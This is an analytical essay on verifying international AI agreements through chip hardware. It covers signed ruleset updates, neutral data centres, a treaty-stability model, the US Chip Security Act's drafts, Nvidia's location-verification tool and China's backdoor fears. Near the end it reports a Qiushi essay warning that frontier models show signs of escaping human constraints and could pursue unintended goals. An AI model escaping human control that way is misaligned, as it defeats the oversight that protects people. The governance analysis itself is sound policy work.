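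As in the 2024 outline, updates would expire, so an owner could not avoid a new rule by keeping the old software. Expiry makes vetoes more dangerous, because an approver could demand concessions by threatening to withhold its signature and let every chip stop working. An approver that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign.

To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would require every approver to agree to a new update but only some fraction of them to extend an existing one. That fraction is hard to choose, as an example with five approvers shows.

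| Signatures needed for an extension | Approvers needed to block it and stop the chips | Approvers needed to extend old rules in secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

The last column matters because an approver could publicly agree to stricter rules and then sign a private extension of the old ones for its own data centres. The two right-hand numbers always add up to six, so guarding against one abuse makes the other easier. A possible remedy is to keep each approver's signing key in a sealed device that numbers everything it signs and rejects contradictory updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to later research.

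The permanent basic rule from the 2024 outline would make deadlock less frightening, especially if it also let chips run models that the approvers had already declared safe. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, but they think that it would be very hard to build into early devices and that major states would not accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

They also consider a ratchet, which would let the rules become looser but never stricter. Owners could then ignore any update they disliked, including one that repaired a security flaw. The first rules would have to be very strict, which they suggest could happen if a major AI incident frightened governments into pausing advanced research.

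A state could not leave a ruleset-based agreement overnight, because it could not by itself rewrite the rules on its chips. If it had its own factories, it could start making chips without guarantee processors, but its rivals would have some time to react.

### A data centre on neutral ground

A host state can seize any building on its territory, whatever the agreement says. Harack and colleagues would therefore put the neutral data centre, where computers check a Prover's records in private, in a country that is not closely aligned with either side. That country or an international institution would run it, and nothing would go in or out unless both sides agreed. Each side might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers, in case of an attack.

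They argue that the host would gain little power, and that having several centres in different countries would stop any one host from threatening to close the service. A Prover that expected a bad result might still use its right to wipe the machines and blame an intruder. The Verifier would still have the cryptographic commitments and could ask for the records again, so the Prover would gain only time. If the Prover then left the agreement, the Verifier would have reason to be suspicious but no finding to show anyone.

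Harack and colleagues also describe much larger neutral centres, where states would train and run models as well as check them. Checking would be simpler because the data would never have to leave the building. States would also have a strong reason to stay, because one that kept 30% of its computing power there could lose that share as soon as it left. Rivals could move their chips in gradually and at the same pace, so that neither took a large risk first.

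An innocent state would face the same loss if its rival wrecked the agreement, and it could lose more than the rival if it had put in more chips. Everyone would also have to trust the building's security. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but they say some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They consider the success or failure of the neutral centre a major crux for AI verification.

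### When it would pay to stay

Critics of AI agreements argue that states would break them to win the race for better AI. Aarne and Petrie examine this with a model of two rival states. Each state values the agreement at 1 and winning the race at *W*. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, such as a great-power war or losing control of AI. If the agreement breaks down, a catastrophe follows with probability *c*. If there is none, the state that broke the agreement first wins with probability *p*. It does better by staying if

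*W*(1 − *c*)*p* < 1.

Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Breaking the agreement is then worth 1.35*p*, where *p* is the state's chance of winning, so the state stays unless *p* is above 74%. Aarne and Petrie think that monitoring could detect cheating quickly enough to keep *p* well below that. They support the 10% with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They reason that an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than the future those researchers had in mind.

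The result depends heavily on how much winning is worth. If it is worth 2, a state would break the agreement with any chance above 56%. The risk of catastrophe would have to be about a third to raise that threshold back to 75%.

The paper also gives a level of risk above which no state would break the agreement, however good its chances, but the formula is wrong. The paper prints *c* > 1/*W*, but setting *p* to 1 in the inequality gives *c* > 1 − 1/*W*. The two agree only when *W* is 2. If *W* is 4, the printed formula gives a level of 25%, but the correct level is 75%. At a 30% risk, a state certain of beating its rival would still get 2.8 by racing, compared with 1 for staying in the agreement.

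Two of the assumptions make agreements look more stable than they are. A defeated state would probably be better off than one destroyed by an AI catastrophe, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% threshold falls to 68%. The model also assumes the agreement removes the risk of catastrophe. If a 5% risk remains, the threshold falls further, to 63%. A government will act on its own estimate of its chances, which may be very high if its engineers have just found a way through the seals.

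The same calculation shows whether a state would join at all. A leading state with an 80% chance of winning would refuse at a 10% risk of catastrophe, because racing would be worth 1.08. It would join only if it put the risk above about 17%, or if its rival offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08 to it. Aarne and Petrie suggest such concessions. They could be modest in this example, but would soon have to be large if the leading state valued winning more.

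The model also affects the choice between chips that only report and chips that refuse forbidden work. If chips only report, a state that catches its rival cheating can drop its own restraints the same day, which limits the cheater's head start. If chips enforce the rules, the cheater can use its chips freely while its rival's are still locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that agreements based on reporting would probably be more stable. But under such an agreement everyone has unrestricted chips ready, so a collapse could start a very fast race.

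### Judging violations, and the bodies that exist in 2026

In the model, any violation that the other side detects ends the agreement. In practice, a state might refuse one inspection, study ways to defeat the seals or train a forbidden AI model in a secret building, and its rivals would have to decide how seriously to take each. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a violator could win back some trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time, although one secret data centre would make its rivals wonder whether there were others.

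In an arrangement between two states, each can judge the other's compliance and retaliate. But other countries would have little reason to believe either one, which matters if punishment depends on their joining sanctions. A third state's verdict would be more credible, as long as neither side could pressure it. An international body could speak for many countries, but a great power might ignore it.

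The International Atomic Energy Agency has the most relevant experience. Its inspectors check nuclear material under agreements with individual states, and according to Wasil and colleagues it uses satellite images to assess what states report and to plan visits. Its board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. But its powers cover nuclear activities, so it would need new legal authority to inspect AI chips, as well as staff with very different training. Copying this referral procedure would also have a political drawback, because the United States and China could each veto any Security Council action against itself.

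Indirect verification could rely on the AI safety and security institutes that governments have set up since 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release and that ten other countries have similar bodies. But the British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that the institute "is not a regulator" and depends on voluntary cooperation. It lists several gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of powers to demand access to models, independent verification of companies' safety claims and powers to halt a release.

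Even with new powers, the institute would be poorly equipped to inspect hardware, because its experience is in testing models, which is little help in judging whether somebody has drilled through a casing. Its legal reach would also be limited, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. The US Commerce Department has legal power over exported chips, but China would regard it as its rival's regulator.

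The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety and security when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. Negotiators would have to settle questions that Wasil and colleagues left to future research in 2024, including what powers an international AI body should have, how it should make decisions and how states should share control of it.

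## May 2025 to December 2026: the American chip tracking bill and the industry

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced in May 2025, is the closest real test of a hardware mandate. The bill concerns where exported AI chips are and whether anyone has diverted them to a forbidden country. It would not require anyone to seal a chip, rack or building, and officials would not learn what the chips were computing. On 8 December 2026, chip-tracking requirements appeared in the text of the annual defence bill, but neither chamber had yet voted on it.

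Supporters want tracking because smuggling is widespread and hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power there. The plausible range was 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, so if the estimate of 660,000 is right, more than half of the smuggling went undetected.

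Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that each sale of a chip gives smugglers a chance to divert it. He said a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Factories outside the United States make the chips, so American investigators are rarely nearby when one goes missing.

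### The Senate text of May 2025

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every advanced AI chip before export. The definition covered any security mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, as well as "a physical security mechanism". A tamper-evident casing would fit this definition, but it would not have been enough by itself because the mechanism also had to verify the chip's location.

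Companies with export licences would have had to report promptly if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The Commerce Department could also have kept a record of where every exported chip was and who was using it.

The bill's second stage came closer to the enclosure proposals. Within a year, Commerce and the Defense Department would have studied whether to require more mechanisms. They would have had to consider ways to prevent tampering, to verify a chip's workload (which a guarantee processor could do), and to change how a chip worked if someone had obtained it illegally (which a hardware licence could do). If Commerce judged any such mechanism appropriate, it would have had to require it within two more years. Commerce could have chosen mechanisms for any national security or foreign policy goal it thought fit, not just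 for catching smugglers.

The May 2025 text therefore did not require an enclosure, but on a plain reading it would have let Commerce require one later without another act of Congress.

### How the House rewrote it

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version on 26 March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the effort had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast presented the bill as a way to keep exported chips away from the Chinese military. The bill had support from both parties, although accounts of the vote differ. Its sponsor, Huizenga, gave the vote as 42–0 in *UNANIMOUS*, while Bloomberg Government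 described a voice vote.

The committee kept the broad definition of a chip security mechanism but added a list of examples, including a periodic audit or inventory at the buyer's approved site and location verification by timed signals (pings) between the chip and a trusted server. Rehman points out that any one item on the list would be enough, and that Commerce would decide which.

The Senate text required chips to be "outfitted" with a mechanism, while the committee text required them to be "secured by" one. Because an audit can secure a chip in this sense, a company might comply with the nearest thing to a hardware mandate without changing any hardware or software.

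In June, Huizenga offered a revised version as an amendment to the defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept most of the committee's deadlines but gave Commerce more freedom.

| | Senate, May 2025 | House committee, March 2026 | Huizenga amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification on every exported chip | A reliable way to check for diversion, which may be an audit | The same, as far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
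| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Required within 180 days | Required by a rule due within one year | Optional part of that rule |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| If Commerce finds them appropriate | It must require them within two more years | It may require them within two more years | It may require them within two more years |

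If the president signed a law on the last day of 2026, the Senate text would have required location verification by the end of June 2027. Huizenga's amendment would require some kind of check by the end of December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not follow until the end of 2030, if at all.

### What Commerce could decide for itself

Huizenga's amendment would give Commerce 210 days to recommend mechanisms that are technically feasible, cost-effective and good for American technological leadership. The later requirement would apply only as far as it matched those recommendations, so Commerce would in effect set the limits of its own duty. It could also apply different rules to different regions and companies, for example by accepting a yearly audit from a trusted cloud company while requiring pings from a new reseller in a country with a smuggling problem.

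A trusted company could also attest that all its chips were accounted for. An American company, or a subsidiary of one, would have to show that it kept continuous and secure control over the chips, including their repair and disposal. This option would suit the large American cloud companies, which run their own data centres abroad. A foreign company could use it only if Commerce judged it reliable.

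Commerce could waive the whole scheme only if it found that tracking put an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security. It would also have to show that many foreign chips were on the market without tracking and that its other powers could not deal with the problem. Rapid growth in China's chip industry could therefore give Commerce grounds to drop the requirement. Before any waiver, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

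The amendment also dropped the requirement for Commerce to study workload verification and ways to change how a stolen chip works, but kept the requirement to study methods of preventing tampering. Separate clauses state that the measure does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would disable a chip outside a permitted area) or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

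These clauses stop anyone from reading the bill as an order to require a kill switch, but they also preserve Commerce's other enforcement powers under export law. They do not promise foreign buyers that no American official will ever require one. Supporters describe the clauses as a ban, which is stronger than the wording supports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware.

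### Did the industry weaken the bill?

Rehman assumes that pressure from industry, mainly the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. The dates are consistent with this. In July 2025 the association and TechNet, another trade group, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the "burdensome" tracking requirements, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress legislated.

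By 29 August, a draft amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) had moved the deadline from 180 days to one year but still required location verification. The longer deadline appeared about six months before the association's better-known objections of March 2026.

Lobbying is a likely cause, but lawmakers may have worked out for themselves that writing a federal rule usually takes longer than 180 days. Huizenga's amendment contains something close to the review the trade groups had asked for, including a duty to consult companies at several stages. The review would begin after the law passed, however, so the industry could use it to influence the rule but not to prevent one.

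### New, untested and potentially infeasible

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill again and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which cites reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. The association's members include Nvidia.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026, is the most thorough outside assessment of these objections. It considered physical inspections, inspections by post and by video, inventory software, and several ways for a chip to report its position. A good method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and pings met all four standards. Satellite positioning and methods that infer a chip's location from its network connections were among those that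 did not meet the security standard.

The team concluded that Commerce could introduce location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", so "potentially infeasible" looks wrong as a description of pings. The phrase fits the committee's text even less well, because that text would have let Commerce accept a physical audit. Both the Senate and House versions also limited the initial requirement to techniques feasible on the day the bill became law. A company could still fear that Commerce officials would judge feasibility badly, but that isn't an objection to the technology.

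It is fairer to call the methods untested. Feldgoise et al. recommend that the Commerce Department first let each company choose its own method, so that the industry can test the options, and decide later whether to mandate one. The House version would allow this, but the Senate version's 180-day deadline would have left little time for testing.

The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Physical inspections did not beat pings in any scenario. Simulations depend on their assumptions, but this result held across so many scenarios that it probably does not depend on any single assumption. The advantage of pings also grows with the number of chips, because pinging another thousand chips costs far less than sending an inspector to visit them. The CSET team would still use inspectors, mainly to follow up suspicious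 results.

The official cost estimate leaves out the cost of building and running a tracking system. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) put the government's cost at $12 million over 2026–2031, mostly for the equivalent of ten more employees at Commerce. It also found that the bill's mandate on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold that federal law sets. For the mandate, the office counted only the expense of answering Commerce's requests for information, and only for firms that need no export licence. It did not count new licence conditions as a mandate, because no exporter is entitled to a licence, and the cost of a tracking system would fall mostly on exporters that need licences.

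The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also argued that location checks would create new weaknesses in the chips and in the systems that rely on them. Any added software can contain mistakes, but the risk depends on the design. A chip that answers a ping has to sign a short message, which many chips can already do. Commerce's optional record of every exported chip, with its location and user, seems more dangerous, because a spy who stole it would learn where the AI data centres of America's allies are.

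### What a missing signal would tell an investigator

CSET expects location verification to give the Commerce Department leads by flagging chips that are not where they should be, and to force smugglers to spend money on evading it. Nobody knows how much smuggling that expense would deter.

Pings are accurate enough for the main task. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the error of a ping at about 20 miles at best. Malaysia is more than a thousand kilometres from mainland China, so a ping could easily show which of the two a chip is in, but not whether somebody had moved it to another data centre across town.

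A smuggler's simplest response would be to keep the chip offline so that it never replies to a check. A missing reply would therefore be evidence of smuggling, but legally held chips sometimes stop replying too. Suppose, for illustration, that companies have exported a million tracked chips, that faults and maintenance stop 1% of them from replying in a given week, and that smugglers have taken 0.5%. Commerce would get no reply from 15,000 chips, 5,000 of them smuggled. It would have good reason to visit if 2,000 chips stopped replying together after delivery to an unknown reseller, but probably not if there were scattered failures in an established data centre. The House texts allow a reasonable time to repair a faulty mechanism, which would remove many of the false alarms but also give smugglers a few more weeks before Commerce investigated.

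The visits require staff, and CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) describes staff shortages and licensing delays at Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security. The ten extra employees in the budget office's estimate would mostly write rules, process licences and prepare reports. Thousands of new leads might overwhelm the bureau, which already struggles with its work.

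The June amendment also made the reporting of suspicious chips optional. Unless Commerce wrote a reporting rule, a company with a working verification system would have no duty under the measure to pass on what it found. If leads are the main benefit of location verification, this was a larger concession than the longer deadlines.

CSET would instead make one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. That body could be Commerce, the chip designer or an independent organisation. A third party certified by Commerce would run the servers, because a seller that checks on its own customers has a conflict of interest.

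Rehman also objects to the audits. The House texts call for "periodic" audits, and an operator who knows the date can prepare. The Super Micro case partly supports this objection, since prosecutors allege that the defendants used replica servers to fool an inspector. Surprise visits would make this harder, but the bill does not require them.

Chinese companies commonly get around export controls by renting time on chips in a permitted country. Even a perfect location check would miss this, because the chips have not moved. An enclosure that recorded what crossed its boundary might help to detect it, but the bill's sponsors never proposed one.

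### Could tracking help the sellers?

Cotton's bill presented tracking as good for business. Its opening section suggested that better detection of smuggling would allow "increased flexibility in export controls", with larger and faster shipments to more countries. It also argued that security mechanisms would help allies protect their hardware from theft and tampering. Huizenga's amendment mentions the benefit of a reliable inventory, which a cloud company with data centres in ten countries might welcome for its own purposes.

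Chip designers also have a reason to track their products because a competitor could take apart a smuggled chip and study its design. Tracking would not prevent this, since the competitor needs only one chip and the smuggler can leave it switched off, but the anti-tampering methods in the bill's second stage might.

The promise of larger markets is more plausible, but no version of the bill guarantees it. Commerce would only have to recommend ways to relax the controls for chips with good security. The budget office predicted that Commerce would instead deny more licences in the short run. *Secure, Governable Chips* proposed a firmer trade, in which the government would commit to market access before companies spent money on the features. rebuilding.tech suggests keeping today's controls and adding new ones only for chips with poor security. A company that invested in security would then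 avoid a loss instead of winning a new market. Washington had also granted part of the market access in January 2026, when it let Nvidia sell the H200 to China without any such law.

Smuggling can be profitable for the seller, which is usually paid before the chip goes missing. At an illustrative $25,000 for the computing power of one H100, Epoch AI's middle estimate would represent $16.5 billion in sales. Nvidia might not lose that much if smuggling stopped, because when demand exceeds supply it can sell the same chips to somebody else. But it gains little financially from catching a smuggler, and it loses sales if an honest customer takes offence and buys elsewhere.

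### Foster's account and Nvidia's own tool

When Cotton and Huizenga introduced the bill, lawmakers said the technology already existed. Nvidia did not confirm this in public. In an interview that *MIT Technology Review* published on 12 November 2026, Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a Democratic co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had agreed in private. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

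Foster wants the bill to pass, and he said that Nvidia never put anything in writing. The company did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Both sides could also have been honest under his account, since an engineer may say that Nvidia can make its chips answer a ping while a trade association worries about a legal duty that would apply to every member and every resale. But Nvidia's later conduct makes it hard to believe that the technology was the main obstacle.

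In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. The company confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the location-verification tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. According to Voltgrid News, customers will use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits.

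Nvidia did not give a starting date, name the chip models or explain what would happen to a customer that refused. It said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist. That total includes chips made by other companies. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Older chips, including the H100s already in circulation, would need a different check.

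Nvidia writes the software and the customer reports through it, whereas CSET advises having an independent body run the system. Commerce would learn about a problem through an audit, and Nvidia has not said whether officials would receive the data at other times. The requirement also applies to the cloud companies that Nvidia knows about, but a smuggler would rather buy through a shell company or a reseller.

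Nvidia announced other changes at the same time. A chief compliance officer would report to the chief executive and the board, and the company would apply worldwide Commerce's new rules on remote access to chips. It also supported writing those rules into law. Its board had created a committee on national security and export controls on 17 November.

### The hearing and the defence bill

In May 2025, the month Cotton introduced the bill, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026, he testified to the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips, and blamed leaks in a "complicated and vast" supply chain. ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) sets the two statements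 side by side.

On the same day, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, backed a group of chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's support mattered because Cotton's bill had gone to his committee in May 2025. The annual defence bill offered a way around the normal process, since Congress nearly always passes one. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. In November lawmakers were still considering whether to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the Senate's version.

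*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) attributes part of the new momentum to concern in Congress over Huang's personal relationship with a former executive of the company Megaspeed. This concern had little to do with location verification. American officials have accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information.

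On 8 December Representative Mike Rogers of Alabama released the text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld report that the bill's more than 4,000 pages include new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Their description could apply to audits as well as pings, so it does not show how much of Huizenga's wording survived or whether companies would have to report what they found. The House could vote as early as that week. The bill would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

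The tracking requirements are part of a larger package that would also give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chris McGuire, a former official on President Biden's National Security Council, said the bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. The remote-access provision addresses the rental problem, which location checks cannot solve. The Blackwell ban weakens the commercial case for tracking, because Nvidia could track every chip it sold and still be unable to sell Blackwell chips in China.

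### What the companies were protecting

Companies in the industry had different interests in this dispute. OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that six tracking firms endorsed the bill in June 2026. A mandate would presumably bring them customers. American cloud companies could comply by attesting to their own chips, while their foreign competitors would need Commerce's approval to do the same. TSMC and other manufacturers that do not design the chips would have had no duties under the June amendment.

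According to Transformer, Nvidia worried most that foreign customers would stop trusting its products, whether because of an actual backdoor or a location check. The Chinese government also opposed such checks. Yet in November 2026 Nvidia itself decided to impose a location check on foreign customers. It may have concluded that they would tolerate one. But a co-sponsor of the bill had also just told the press that tracking was easy, and Nvidia's chief executive was due before the Senate three days later. Under that much pressure, a company might accept a requirement it still disliked in order to keep control of the software, the choice of customers and the timetable.

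If Nvidia wanted to keep control, an enclosure would be much harder for it to accept than a location check. A location check on a recent chip is mostly software, while a sealed casing with a guarantee processor would take years to add to new products. A rival state would also want its engineers to examine the design, whereas no version of the Chip Security Act would have made Nvidia show its chip designs to anyone abroad. House negotiators cut the bill's references to workload verification and to changing how stolen chips work. This suggests that the features closest to an enclosure were the hardest to defend, although the drafts do not show who wanted them removed.

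The bill was also an American rule for data centres in other countries. Huizenga's amendment expressly exempts chips inside the United States, whereas an agreement between rivals would have to cover both sides. Foreign governments would have had no vote on the mechanism and no right to inspect American chips in return. The amendment would require the Commerce Department to explain how its rules could work in countries with strict data laws, but those countries would still have to decide whether to allow the chips to send data to the US government.

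## July 2025 onward: China, chip-importing countries and the fear of foreign control

China reacted to the American tracking bill while it was still a proposal. On 31 July 2025, less than three months after Cotton introduced the bill, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors (hidden means of access) in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China as a weaker chip that complied with American export rules, and the Trump administration had just reversed an effective ban on selling it there.

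### What the regulator alleged

China's cyberspace regulator wrote that recent disclosures had revealed serious security problems in Nvidia's chips, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. It added that American lawmakers had called for tracking and location features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It did not name the experts or describe the security problems. The regulator required Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting material, according to Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025).

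None of this was evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. A call to put tracking in future chips doesn't show what is in a chip already on sale, and a company may know how to build a feature without having built it. Better evidence would have been firmware that responded to an undocumented command, or unexplained messages from a chip to an outside address.

The regulator had more reason to worry about future chips. The Senate bill would have let the Commerce Department require stronger mechanisms later. The American researchers who proposed chip controls in 2024 had also argued that much of the technology was already in use. They meant to show the controls were practical, but a suspicious buyer could conclude that Nvidia had already installed them.

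Nvidia could not have proved that its chips had no hidden functions. Chinese engineers could search the firmware and monitor traffic on the cables for weeks, but a hidden function might activate only on a certain date or after receiving a particular string of data. Cutting up a few chips would not show that the rest were safe, just as British officials had not been able to tell from Huawei's source code what was running in their networks.

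### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia responded publicly in August 2025 with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denied that the company's chips contained any of the three and argued that they never should. The statement recommended independent validation as good security practice but offered no audit or test results for the H20.

Nvidia argued that a built-in switch would help hackers. This is a strong objection to a remote shutdown command, because Nvidia's processors are used in medical scanners and air traffic systems, and one stolen key might stop many of them. The objection is much weaker against a device that only counts operations or answers a location check, because a hacker who took it over could falsify its reports but could not use it to shut anything down.

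The statement also distinguished a hardware switch from a phone's remote-wipe feature, which the owner can choose to use. A hardware licence falls between the two, because the buyer knows about it but cannot refuse it. Nvidia mostly attacked controls that work without the user's "knowledge and consent". Publishing a control's design would inform users about it but would not secure their consent.

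In November 2026, Nvidia said it would require foreign neoclouds to use its location tool. The customers know about the tool, and Nvidia presents it as a way to verify where chips are, so the requirement did not contradict the company's denial. But in 2025 Nvidia had defended software that users controlled, and these customers would no longer have a choice about using the tool. A foreign government could reasonably ask what else Nvidia might make compulsory under pressure from Washington.

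### What China bought afterwards

Less than two weeks after the summons, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had told companies to avoid the H20. Its unnamed sources said the advice was strongest for government and national security work. A backdoor would do the most harm there, so the advice was consistent with a sincere fear of one.

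China's later treatment of the H200, a much more powerful chip, looks more like industrial policy. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing was slow to let the chips in. In July 2026 Beijing was reportedly ready to allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal, according to analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). That month the American commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

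By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200 chips, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). If Beijing set that condition, fear of leaks is unlikely to be the reason, because a chip in Malaysia could leak a Chinese company's data as easily as one in Shanghai. The condition would, however, leave the domestic market to Chinese chipmakers.

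In November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China. She did not say why or for how long.

Because of these decisions, an American mandate for controls inside legally exported chips would miss most of China's computing power. Epoch AI's middle estimate implies that China had the computing power of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, and an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. If each of the ten approved companies received 10,000 H200s, those chips would make up less than 5% of the new total. Adding the 600,000 in Hong Kong would raise the share to about a quarter. The true shares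 would be lower, because China added other chips in 2026.

Chinese companies are also moving some work to domestic chips. China Mobile's Hubei branch and Huawei said they had tested Huawei's Ascend hardware on a live telephone network in June 2026, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in the party-run *Global Times*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, told the newspaper that training the largest models still required advanced hardware but that many uses of finished models did not. China therefore still has a reason to buy American chips, though a weaker one than before. Washington would need China's agreement to put sealed devices on Huawei's chips.

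### Chinese warnings about AI risk

On 16 November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") by Qing Yuan (2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that humans did not intend and even threaten human survival, and that no country could handle such risks alone. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), posted eleven days later, is an extract from the same essay.

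A government that believed this would have reason to want checks on its rivals, but the essay does not propose inspecting hardware. Qing Yuan calls for states to have the right to choose their own form of regulation and objects to imposing a single model on everyone. The essay also blames unilateral export controls for damaging trust between the great powers and making it harder for them to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. It recommends starting cooperation with less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

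The essay's authority is also uncertain. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The essay also does not call for slower development.

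Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance, had gone further in January in People's Daily's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"). He said it would be better to slow down a little and make AI safe than to rush. People's Daily also quotes him as saying that the world needs an efficient international body with the power to act. He wanted it to coordinate AI governance, which might or might not include examining computers.

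The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese officials have been preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers describe. It also says that Chinese developers promote models with downloadable weights partly because security teams can inspect and modify them. Similar reasoning would favour a guarantee processor with a published design. But letting outsiders examine a product is a much smaller concession than letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre.

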